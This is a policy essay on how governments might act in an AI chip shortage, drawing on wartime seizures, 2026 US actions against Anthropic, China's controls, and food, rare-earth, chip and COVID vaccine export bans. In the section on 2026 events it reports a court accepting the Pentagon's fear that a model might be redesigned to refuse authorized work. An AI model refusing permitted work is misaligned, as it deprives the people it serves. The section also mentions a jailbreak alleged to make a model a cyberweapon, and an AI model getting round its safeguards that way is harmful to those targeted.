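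Competition between AI companies may be worth more than the larger training run that combining their chips would allow. OpenAI bet early on models that reason at length before answering, and its competitors followed. A single government program would have had to choose that approach on its own. Once chip deliveries stopped, better methods would also be the only way to keep improving models, so losing independent teams would do more harm during a shortage.

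### The railroads and the steel mills

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railroad executives promised to run their lines as one system. Antitrust law hindered this, and each company still had reasons to keep freight on its own tracks. Government agencies marked so much freight as urgent that the labels no longer helped railroads decide what to move first. On one busy division of the Pennsylvania Railroad, about 85 percent of the freight had priority. By December, loaded cars had jammed the approaches to the eastern ports, and President Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads under a 1916 law that allowed it in wartime.

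William McAdoo, whom Wilson put in charge of the railroads, sent freight over less crowded lines, shared locomotives and terminals between companies, and cut duplicate passenger trains. The government paid the owners rent equal to their average earnings over the three years to June 1917. The congestion eased in 1918, partly because the weather improved. The government raised freight rates but still lost more than $1 billion. It returned the lines to their owners in March 1920. Congress rejected a union-backed plan for permanent public ownership.

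The federal takeover of the railroads, which McAdoo ran, is the best precedent for a government that turns to merger because setting priorities has failed. But McAdoo gained a lot from spare capacity that was in the wrong place, and a merger of AI companies in the tight market of 2026 would have uncovered much less spare capacity. AI researchers also have more places to go than railroad workers did.

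In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Department to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property if he followed certain steps, but his lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The workers struck for 53 days after the ruling.

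President Wilson took over the railroads in 1917 under a statute that covered them, while President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without using the seizure statutes available to him. Congress has since let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire, so a president who wanted to seize a frontier AI company would probably need a new law. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote that provision for "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether it covers a data center.

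### What the US government did in 2026

After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in February, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In a sense this was the reverse of nationalization, since the government shut the company out, but it also showed other companies what could happen if they refused the Pentagon's terms.

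The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse authorized work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels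 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government intervened more directly on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but contestable, since it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

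The government's stated worry was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it could make Fable useful as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

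Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for official clearance before a wider launch in July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's fuller argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, contends that the treatment of Anthropic made the program voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the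 same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Proposals for public ownership came in the same month. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would give a public fund voting rights and board seats. Days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake for months. Sacks objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. A public owner would also share the losses, which OpenAI's internal documents projected would total $44 billion at that company between 2023 and 2029.

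The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, the Commerce Department cited a security flaw, and supporters of public stakes mostly wanted to share AI's profits. None of this was a response to a chip shortage. Withdrawing Fable must have freed some of the chips that ran it, but the government didn't ask for them. The year's events are good evidence that an American administration can take control of a model's release within hours, but they are no evidence that a chip shortage would make it want to.

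### How China directs its companies

China already uses several of these tools routinely. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. State-linked investors also hold 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with the right to appoint a director.

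Beijing also influences who gets chips. In 2025, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. The government reportedly required state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips and decided how SMIC divided its scarce output, giving Huawei priority. In early 2026, officials reportedly approved a first batch of H200 imports for a few big internet companies while others waited.

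Government direction of AI companies can waste compute. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs reportedly kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, which delayed the model.

China is the closest thing to a test of whether a chip shortage leads to a merger of AI companies. It has been short of advanced chips for years, and its government has wider powers over companies than Washington does, yet its leading AI companies still compete with each other. This is fairly strong evidence that a partial shortage doesn't make merger inevitable, even where the law would allow it. A complete halt in chip supply might still lead Beijing to merge the companies, particularly if it expected Washington to pool American compute.

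### Would state control make a race more dangerous?

State control could make a race less intense in three ways. Merging companies into one program would remove the domestic competition that may lead them to cut safety testing short. A government also can't credibly promise a foreign rival that its companies will limit their training unless it can make them comply. Finally, tighter security would make models harder to steal, so a state that is ahead could give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

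A rival is likely to see a state AI program as a military one. On the day the controls on Anthropic ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If Washington merged its AI companies after such a statement, Beijing would have good reason to prepare for a military threat.

Secrecy would probably add to the alarm. Companies publish research and test scores and sell their models to the public, which gives foreign governments a rough idea of what the models can do. A secret program would leave rivals to guess. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the United States expanded its own forces partly in response. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

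A simple mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman provides an argument on the other side. In it, teams race to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care. Having more teams can make disaster more likely, which is a reason to merge them. But better information about the other teams also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners could win. The model is based on the assumption that a team without this information makes a sensible average guess about its rivals. Frightened governments often assume the worst instead, so the missile gap seems a better guide to a race between states.

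Government control can also unsettle allies. Sobhan reports that after the June withdrawal, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and called for European AI independence. If more governments tried to build their own AI during a chip shortage, competition for the same chips would increase.

The milder powers are probably the most useful for negotiation. A government with clear authority to inspect and delay models could carry out an agreement without owning the companies, and foreign inspectors could enter a commercial data center more easily than one that does classified work. The American system of 2026 provided some of that authority but kept the rules secret. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that even the benchmark for deciding which models the system covers is classified. Conner points out that nobody outside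 the process knows whether companies in the program may still share models with foreign governments. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test its safeguards before releasing Fable 5. A ban on sharing would end one of the few ways governments now check each other's AI.

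## Export bans during shortages, from grain and rare earths to chips

A government that is short of chips can also ban their export. No state has yet banned AI chip exports to supply its own buyers, but grain exporters have banned food exports many times, and economists have measured how one ban leads to the next. Chips differ from grain in that no country makes an AI chip alone, so a government that bans exports risks losing supplies it needs from other countries.

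### How one ban leads to another

An export ban holds down domestic prices by keeping goods at home that would have been sold abroad. Foreign buyers compete for the remaining supply and pay more. Traders in other exporting countries then ship more abroad to earn the higher price, which raises prices in those countries too and gives their governments a reason to impose their own bans.

The size of the price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1 percent. If no other seller can fill the gap, then roughly

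*price rise = share of supply lost ÷ elasticity*

Suppose importers buy 100 million tons of wheat a year at $200 a ton, and the elasticity is 0.2. If an exporter that sells 10 million tons bans exports, the price has to rise by about 50 percent (10 ÷ 0.2), to $300, for importers to cut their purchases by 10 percent. If a second exporter of the same size follows, importers have to cut their purchases by 20 percent, and the price reaches about $400. The formula is a straight-line approximation. If the elasticity stayed at 0.2 at every price, the first ban would raise the price by 69 percent.

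Importing governments often make the price increase worse by cutting tariffs or subsidizing food, which keeps their people buying as before. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better and anyone who stays seated sees less. If every country passes on only half of a change in the world price to its own consumers, a shock moves the world price twice as far as it would if they passed on all of it.

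Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, model the chain reaction. They assume that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so governments try to keep food prices from rising above a familiar level. In their simplest case, two exporters do this by taxing exports. Suppose that when both add a dollar of tax, the world price rises by 50 cents. A bad harvest lifts the world price by $10, so both governments add a $10 tax to keep home prices steady. That raises the world price by another $5, they add $5 more, and so on. The total rise is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = $20, twice the original shock. In general, the multiplier is

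*1 ÷ (1 − s)*

where *s* is the share of a common tax that ends up in the world price. That share is higher when foreign buyers find it hard to do without the good. At 80 cents on the dollar, the same harvest would raise the price by $50. The chain is weaker when exporters differ, because some governments start to worry at much higher prices than others.

### What happened to food

Between 2005 and 2008 the world price of rice rose by 127 percent and the price of wheat by 114 percent. Martin and Anderson attribute about 45 percent of the rice increase and 30 percent of the wheat increase to governments that changed their trade barriers to protect domestic buyers. They measured these barriers by the gap between domestic and border prices, which can also open for reasons other than policy, such as slow transport. They also assumed that harvests couldn't respond in time and that demand was equally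 elastic everywhere, so the figures are rough.

India restricted rice exports in late 2007, and Vietnam and others followed. By May 2008 some rice was selling for more than $1,000 a ton, although the world's harvest had been good. The price fell quickly after news that Japan might sell the Philippines rice from its stocks, even though Japan had shipped almost none of it. A reserve can therefore lower prices before anyone uses it, if buyers believe they will be able to buy from it.

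Giordani and colleagues tested their model on monthly data for 77 countries and 33 foods from 2008 to 2011, when governments took 281 measures to restrict exports or ease imports. Governments were more likely to act on a food when other countries had already done so. Once the researchers accounted for other countries' measures, the food's price explained less, and in one of their two statistical models it no longer had a significant effect. Staple prices were 1.1 to 2.8 percent higher for each additional percentage point of trade that such measures covered. That is less than the 5 percent the formula gives for an elasticity of 0.2, as expected, since many of the measures were only partial.

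The result held when the study used rainfall and election dates to separate governments' reactions to each other from their reactions to the same bad news. But the size of the effect is uncertain. A typical increase in other countries' restrictions made a government between 0.75 and 8.55 percent more likely to act, depending on the model.

Exporters restricted grain sales again in 2022, after Russia's invasion cut off much of Ukraine's grain. Egypt, Serbia and Kazakhstan were among those that limited wheat or flour exports. India banned most wheat exports in May, after a heat wave damaged its crop and weeks after its leaders had talked of feeding the world. Wheat futures in Chicago rose almost 6 percent on the next trading day, although India was a minor exporter.

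Indonesia, the largest producer of palm oil, banned exports in late April to make cooking oil cheaper at home. It lifted the ban less than a month later because storage tanks were filling and farmers were protesting that they couldn't get a decent price for their fruit. Export bans cost domestic producers money, and those producers are often best placed to get the bans lifted. Nvidia and TSMC would presumably object to a ban on chip exports at least as strongly as Indonesia's farmers objected to this one.

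### The shortage exception in trade law

The main global rule on export bans is Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Its first paragraph forbids members from banning or restricting exports. Paragraph 2(a) exempts restrictions that a country has "temporarily applied" to deal with "critical shortages" of food or other goods essential to that country.

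China relied on the exemption in an earlier dispute over industrial minerals and lost. According to Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Rules Against Chinese Export Restrictions*, China argued that restrictions could last for years if a mineral's reserves were limited, but the WTO's appeal judges read "temporarily" to mean for a limited time. A ban on AI chips that expired when a destroyed fab reopened would have a better chance of qualifying, because chips are essential to a modern economy and the shortage would have an end date, even if it were four years away.

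A government that didn't qualify could use other legal routes. Article XI doesn't cover export taxes, and a high enough tax has the same effect as a ban. China gave up most of its freedom to tax exports when it joined the WTO, but most members never did. Another article lets a state take whatever action it considers necessary for its essential security in a war or international emergency, and the United States maintains that only the state concerned can judge this. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but the United States was still adding new controls in November 2026.

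Enforcement is also slow. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. Many governments don't report their restrictions. The WTO's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) counted 46 members that had restricted exports early in the pandemic, but only 13 of them had notified the organization.

Article XIII also requires permitted restrictions to treat all foreign buyers alike. A government that wanted to supply chips to its allies but not to most other countries would therefore have trouble using the shortage exception, and would probably have to justify the measure on security grounds.

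### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in strong magnets and chipmaking machines. China, which dominates their production, limited exports with quotas for years and cut the annual quota by about 40 percent in 2010.

That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands. Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stalled. *Export Control of Natural Resources* (2011) calls this a de facto embargo, although Beijing denied ordering one and researchers still disagree about how far deliveries fell. Some rare earth prices rose more than tenfold by the middle of 2011, then collapsed as manufacturers found ways to use less and mines opened elsewhere, including one in Australia that Japan had helped finance.

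The United States, the European Union and Japan took China to the WTO in 2012 and won in August 2014. Bond and Trachtman explain in *China–Rare Earths* that the appeal judges found China couldn't excuse its export duties under the GATT's general exceptions, because its terms of WTO membership ruled those duties out. The judges also rejected China's claim that the quotas conserved a scarce resource. The law did work, but China abolished the quotas only in January 2015, more than four years after cutting them, when prices had already fallen.

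When Beijing next restricted rare earths, it had a stronger legal justification because it used export licenses and cited national security. In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep tariffs, it began requiring a license for each export of seven rare earths. In October 2025 it added five more, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. It also claimed authority over foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with foreign goods that depend on American chip technology. The October rules singled out chips, and officials would decide case by case on exports meant for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, which include every leading AI chip.

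After Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea, Beijing paused the October measures for a year. On November 9, 2026, a day before the pause ran out, Beijing extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing rules stayed in force throughout. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which the best magnets need, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

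China had also banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other materials used in electronics. According to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the government has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027, but still forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users. In early December 2026, companies could buy most of these materials, some only with a license, and the Chinese government could reinstate the wider bans within weeks.

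### Relief and coercion

The Indonesian and Chinese bans had different purposes. Indonesia stopped exports to all countries to make cooking oil cheaper at home, and the ban would have been pointless if oil had been plentiful there. China had no shortage of gallium when it banned exports to one country, and a political deal ended that ban, at least for a time.

The two kinds of ban also spread differently. A ban that relieves a shortage at home raises prices for all foreign buyers, which gives other exporters a reason to copy it. A coercive ban on one country leaves other buyers with as much supply as before, or more. For example, rents for AI chips fell elsewhere when Washington restricted overseas rentals to Chinese customers in November 2026. Coercive bans spread because the target retaliates, usually by withholding something else.

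In a chip shortage, a US ban on sales to China would leave more chips for American companies and also slow a rival, so it would be hard to tell which was the purpose. Officials could stress whichever one suited the audience, and Beijing would probably assume the ban was meant to slow China. A ban that covered all foreign buyers and had an end date would be easier to accept as an emergency measure, although it would hurt many more countries.

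### Nexperia

The best test of what happens when governments withhold parts of a chip is the case of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple components for airbags, power steering and central locking, which cost a few cents each. Wingtech, a partly state-owned Chinese company, owns Nexperia. Nexperia made many of its chips on wafers in Europe but sent 70 to 80 percent of its output to China for testing and packaging, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*.

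The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024. In late September 2025, it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and so to Nexperia. Dutch court papers show that officials had expected Nexperia to need a new chief executive before it could get an exemption.

On September 30 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952, to take the power to block the company's decisions. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the chief executive had been improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign entity, and Europe might have lost its supply in an emergency. The government denies that it acted under American pressure. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under a trustee.

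China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants in early October. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to the plant in Dongguan, so neither half of the company was getting what it needed from the other. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda and Nissan cut production. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers often use versions tailored to a particular part, and changing suppliers takes time.

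China and the Netherlands both backed down in November. China began to grant exemptions from its export ban after the truce between Trump and Xi. *China lifts ban on Nexperia chip exports* (Shubhendu, 2025) reports that Aumovio, a German parts maker, had a written exemption by November 6. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, calling China's steps to restore the chip supply a show of goodwill. China got most of what it wanted by blocking exports of cheap chips for about a month.

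The company didn't recover, however. Nexperia (2025) warned on the day the order ended that full supply still depended on its Chinese units, which had stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands. In July 2026 the two governments agreed to leave the dispute to the companies. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that a Chinese court then froze more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets. By November Nexperia was suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain, as *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports.

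The Chinese unit replaced the missing wafers with Chinese ones. In August 2026 its head said that it was close to making its chips entirely from local sources and had shipped more than 40 billion chips in 11 months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. The Dongguan plant was probably still well below its old output, since Nexperia made about 100 billion chips in 2022 and the plant had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments before the dispute. But it had survived without Dutch wafers, and the Dutch could no longer threaten it by withholding them.

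Export bans would be harsher for AI chips because key suppliers are harder to replace. Many companies can make a simple wafer for an airbag chip, but China has spent years and a great deal of money trying to replace Dutch lithography machines and South Korean high-bandwidth memory, with limited success.

### Putting home buyers first in chips

The American bill closest to a grain ban is the GAIN AI Act. Before selling advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern", a company would have had to certify that American buyers had already had the chance to buy them and that no Americans were still waiting. The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final law that December. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist.

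The Commerce Department still adopted part of the idea in a January 2026 regulation that allowed sales of the H200 to China. Sellers had to certify that the United States had enough chips and that the exports wouldn't take factory capacity from American orders. The regulation also capped sales to China at half the volume that American customers received.

Such a right of first refusal allows exports only when no American buyer is waiting, so in a severe shortage, when some American buyer always is, it becomes a ban without any new decision by the government. As long as it covers only China and a few other countries, allied buyers are unaffected. If Congress extended it to every foreign buyer, it would resemble India's wheat ban. Even CNAS, which wants to keep chips from China during the shortage, argues for exporting them aggressively to allies, partly because American AI companies need data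 centers abroad.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on AI know-how. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would require licenses to export 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on a server abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through an app or website. The draft exempts technology that companies have already published. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

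A country that exports a copy of a model still has the model, so this isn't a shortage measure. It could still matter in a shortage, because a country that couldn't get Nvidia chips might want to build clusters from Huawei's, and Beijing could then withhold the engineering knowledge as well as the chips.

Taiwan and South Korea also mainly restrict know-how and sales to particular buyers. Taiwan requires TSMC to keep its newest processes at home, and in June 2025 it began requiring a license to supply Huawei or SMIC. South Korea reviews foreign transfers of its most advanced memory technology. Neither government has reserved AI chips for domestic users, and neither has much reason to, since their chipmakers' customers have most of their data centers abroad.

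Taiwan has tried once to coerce another country by restricting chip exports. In September 2025 it announced curbs on South Africa, which had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. It suspended them two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. A country with less to lose from angering its customers might have kept the curbs longer.

### Does the threat of withheld inputs prevent bans?

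Making an AI chip requires Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, Taiwanese wafers, an American design and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If memory deliveries fell by 10 percent, deliveries of finished AI chips would fall by about as much once stocks ran out, however many wafers TSMC made. Each supplier can therefore make a powerful threat to withhold deliveries.

It also removes most of the motive for a relief ban. A country that stops exporting wheat can eat what it keeps, but if South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory, it would have no processors to use the memory with. So the food multiplier probably doesn't carry over to components, because the next supplier gains nothing by copying the ban. It could still apply to finished chips, which any country with a data center can use.

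Coercive bans have a worse record. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began to require a license for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and screens. South Korea depended on Japan for most of its supply, but Japanese electronics companies also bought much of their memory from South Korea. This mutual dependence didn't prevent the restrictions, but it may have limited them, since Japan kept approving licenses and South Korean fabs kept running. South Korea found other suppliers for some of the chemicals, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

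The United States and China have retaliated against each other more openly, each knowing that the other could respond. On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools to China, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's wider rare earth controls of October 2025 came ten days after the US rule that covered Nexperia.

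But both also stopped when the damage became serious. The truce of November 2025 paused the new American blacklist rule and the new Chinese controls, and *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both sides formally extended it a year later. A week after that, Washington announced its restrictions on overseas rentals. Beijing could have responded by letting the gallium ban return on November 28, but it extended the suspension on November 24. This is one case with only two months of restraint, but it shows that a new restriction on compute doesn't always bring an immediate ban in return.

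So the threat of withheld inputs seems to discourage the most damaging bans better than the smaller ones that lead up to them. The threat also weakens with use, because buyers find other suppliers. Japan did so for rare earths after 2010 and South Korea for chemicals after 2019, and Nexperia's Chinese plant replaced its wafers in less than a year. The hardest parts of an AI chip take much longer to replace, so threats to withhold them should remain effective for years.

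In a supply crisis, how well the threat of retaliation deters export bans would depend on how much chip production survived. Suppose an earthquake destroyed a third of TSMC's advanced capacity, and Washington barred exports of finished AI chips to everyone, including allies. South Korea could retaliate by withholding the memory those chips need, and the United States would lose new chips it badly wanted. A ban that included allies would therefore be reckless, and American officials would probably see that.

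If a war stopped all of TSMC's advanced fabs, South Korea's threat to withhold memory would be much weaker, because AI companies have little use for memory without new processors to attach it to. The Netherlands would still have some influence because it supplies machines for replacement fabs, but that influence would not matter for years. Suppliers would therefore have the least power to stop governments from keeping finished chips at home when those governments were most tempted to do so.

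## What states did with vaccines and protective equipment in COVID-19

When masks and ventilators ran short worldwide in early 2020, many governments openly restricted exports of them. In the vaccine shortage that followed, the richest governments relied mainly on purchase contracts and priority orders, which kept doses at home without a formal ban. Governments could secure chips the same way, so a count of export bans might miss much of the competition.

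### Masks and ventilators

China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic and was the first country to run short of them. From the last week of January through February 2020, it imported about 2 billion masks, while its exports fell. In *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (2022), trade economist Chad Bown describes how this took supplies off the world market shortly before other countries needed them.

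Italy was the first EU country to be overwhelmed, in late February. France and Germany, two of Europe's major suppliers of protective equipment, then acted on their own (Bown, 2020). On March 4 France requisitioned all the masks in the country (Global Trade Alert, 2020), and Germany banned exports of masks and gloves. Both measures applied to other EU members, including Italy. Ministers from smaller EU countries complained at a crisis meeting that week, though the Czech Republic had itself stopped exports of disinfectant (Medical Xpress, 2020).

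The EU then moved the barrier to its outer border. On March 15 it began to require a license for exports of protective equipment to the rest of the world, according to Medical Xpress' *EU limits medical equipment exports in virus fight* (2020). Germany kept its ban on shipments to other members until March 19 (Global Compliance News, 2020), and France's requisition order ran until May 31. The EU exempted Norway, Switzerland and several other neighbors from the licensing rule on March 20, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2020). The licensing scheme was to last six weeks. The EU followed it with a narrower one, which it let lapse in late May.

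India banned exports of ventilators in March. In April President Trump pressed 3M, an American manufacturer, to stop sending respirator masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected, and the two sides agreed that it would bring 166.5 million respirators to the United States over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and could keep supplying its other customers.

Simon Evenett, the economist who runs Global Trade Alert, counted 24 governments that had limited exports of medical goods by March 11, 2020, and 54 ten days later (*Tackling Coronavirus*, 2020). By April 23, the WTO had found restrictions in 80 countries and customs territories, counting each EU member separately. The restrictions most often covered masks and face shields. Australia, Canada and Japan apparently never stopped their manufacturers from filling foreign orders.

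The mask shortage eased fairly quickly because factories could increase production within weeks. China's exports had mostly resumed by April and then surged, although prices stayed high. But many of the restrictions outlasted the emergency. According to Evenett's *Export Curbs on Essential Goods in the Wake of COVID-19* (2021), written for the German research institute IDOS, 147 curbs on medical exports were in force at the peak in April 2020 and 100 were still in force in 2021. These counts treat a license that officials always grant the same as a complete ban, so they are a poor measure of how many masks failed to arrive. They still suggest governments are slower to lift export controls than to impose them.

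### Buying doses in advance

In an advance purchase agreement, a government orders vaccine before anyone knows whether it works, often paying part of the price up front. These contracts helped create the supply, because companies normally wait for the results of a large trial before they build production lines, and the American and British governments paid them to build earlier. In August 2020, for example, the United States agreed to pay the start-up Moderna $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, with a bonus of $3 a dose if regulators authorized the vaccine by the end of January.

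The contracts also determined who got doses first. If a company can make 100 million doses a month and one government has ordered the first 300 million, all other buyers must wait three months, even though the company is free to sell them every dose it makes after that.

*The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club* (Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues, 2021) found that by March 2021 seven buyers (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) had ordered about 4.3 billion doses, more than three per inhabitant. The orders were sensible insurance because some of the vaccines were likely to fail. But several succeeded, and the same buyers then had priority for several vaccines. The United States held AstraZeneca doses that its own regulator had not authorized, and in March 2021 it agreed to lend about 4 million of them to Mexico and Canada.

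Some contracts had almost the same effect as an export ban. British ministers said that their deal with AstraZeneca required the company's British plants to supply Britain exclusively. Britain also reserved a factory in Wales for 18 months to put vaccine into vials, so other buyers could use the factory only with the British government's consent. According to press reports, the British health secretary had earlier blocked a partnership between Oxford University and the American company Merck because he feared that the US government would keep the doses.

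### Priority for inputs

The United States also gave its vaccine contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson received ratings in September 2020 and AstraZeneca in October, according to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022). Pfizer at first refused a rated contract. It then had trouble getting supplies, perhaps because suppliers were serving its competitors first, and accepted a rating in December.

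The ratings gave the government's doses priority at each company's American plants, and gave the companies priority for filters, bioreactor bags and other supplies. Catalent, which puts drugs into vials for other companies, had to drop a treatment for thyroid eye disease to make room for vaccines. Nobody knows how many other orders the ratings displaced.

A priority of this kind can cut foreign output without stopping any shipments at the border. Suppose a supplier makes enough filters for 100 million doses a month and sells half to plants at home and half to plants abroad. If the plants at home expand and use their ratings to take filters for 80 million doses, customs officers would see only a drop in the supplier's exports, but output abroad would fall by 60 percent, from 50 million doses a month to 20 million.

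In March and April 2021, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's largest vaccine maker, accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine supplies. The French president and executives at Novavax and CureVac made similar complaints. The US government denied that there was a ban. *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) concludes that the accusation was impossible to refute because the government didn't disclose how it was using the ratings.

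The United States eased the pressure case by case. In late April, during a severe wave of infections in India, it sent filters reserved for its own AstraZeneca production to the Serum Institute. In May it helped CureVac, a German company, after the EU intervened. In early June it removed the ratings for three vaccines that Americans weren't using. The help went to those with a powerful advocate, and it wasn't always well directed, since CureVac's vaccine had disappointing trial results that June.

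It is harder to say how much damage the ratings did. Bown and Bollyky think that American manufacturers might have outbid foreign ones even without the ratings, and that the lack of public money to expand the supply of inputs may have mattered more. Suppliers also couldn't charge extra for rated orders, which Bown suspects gave them less reason to expand.

### Europe's licenses and India's halt

In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU that it could deliver at most 40 million of the 100 million doses due by the end of March. On January 30 the EU began to require a license for vaccine exports, and officials could refuse a license if the shipment threatened the EU's own contracts. The EU exempted exports to many neighbors and 92 poorer countries. Officials approved nearly every request, but in March Italy blocked the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

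India's restriction was less formal, with no published ban, but it did far more harm. In February the Serum Institute said it "has been directed to prioritize the huge needs of India". Exports had reached about 66 million doses when they almost stopped in the spring, and large exports resumed only in the autumn.

COVAX, an international program meant to supply rich and poor countries alike, had counted on the Serum Institute for a large share of its early doses. It had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. India's halt on exports was one cause of the delay. COVAX had also raised its money and signed many of its contracts later than rich governments did. Bown and Bollyky blame its early trouble mostly on producing countries that would not share enough doses. By the end of July 2021, the world had given about 4 billion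 doses, but only about 3 percent of Africans had received at least one.

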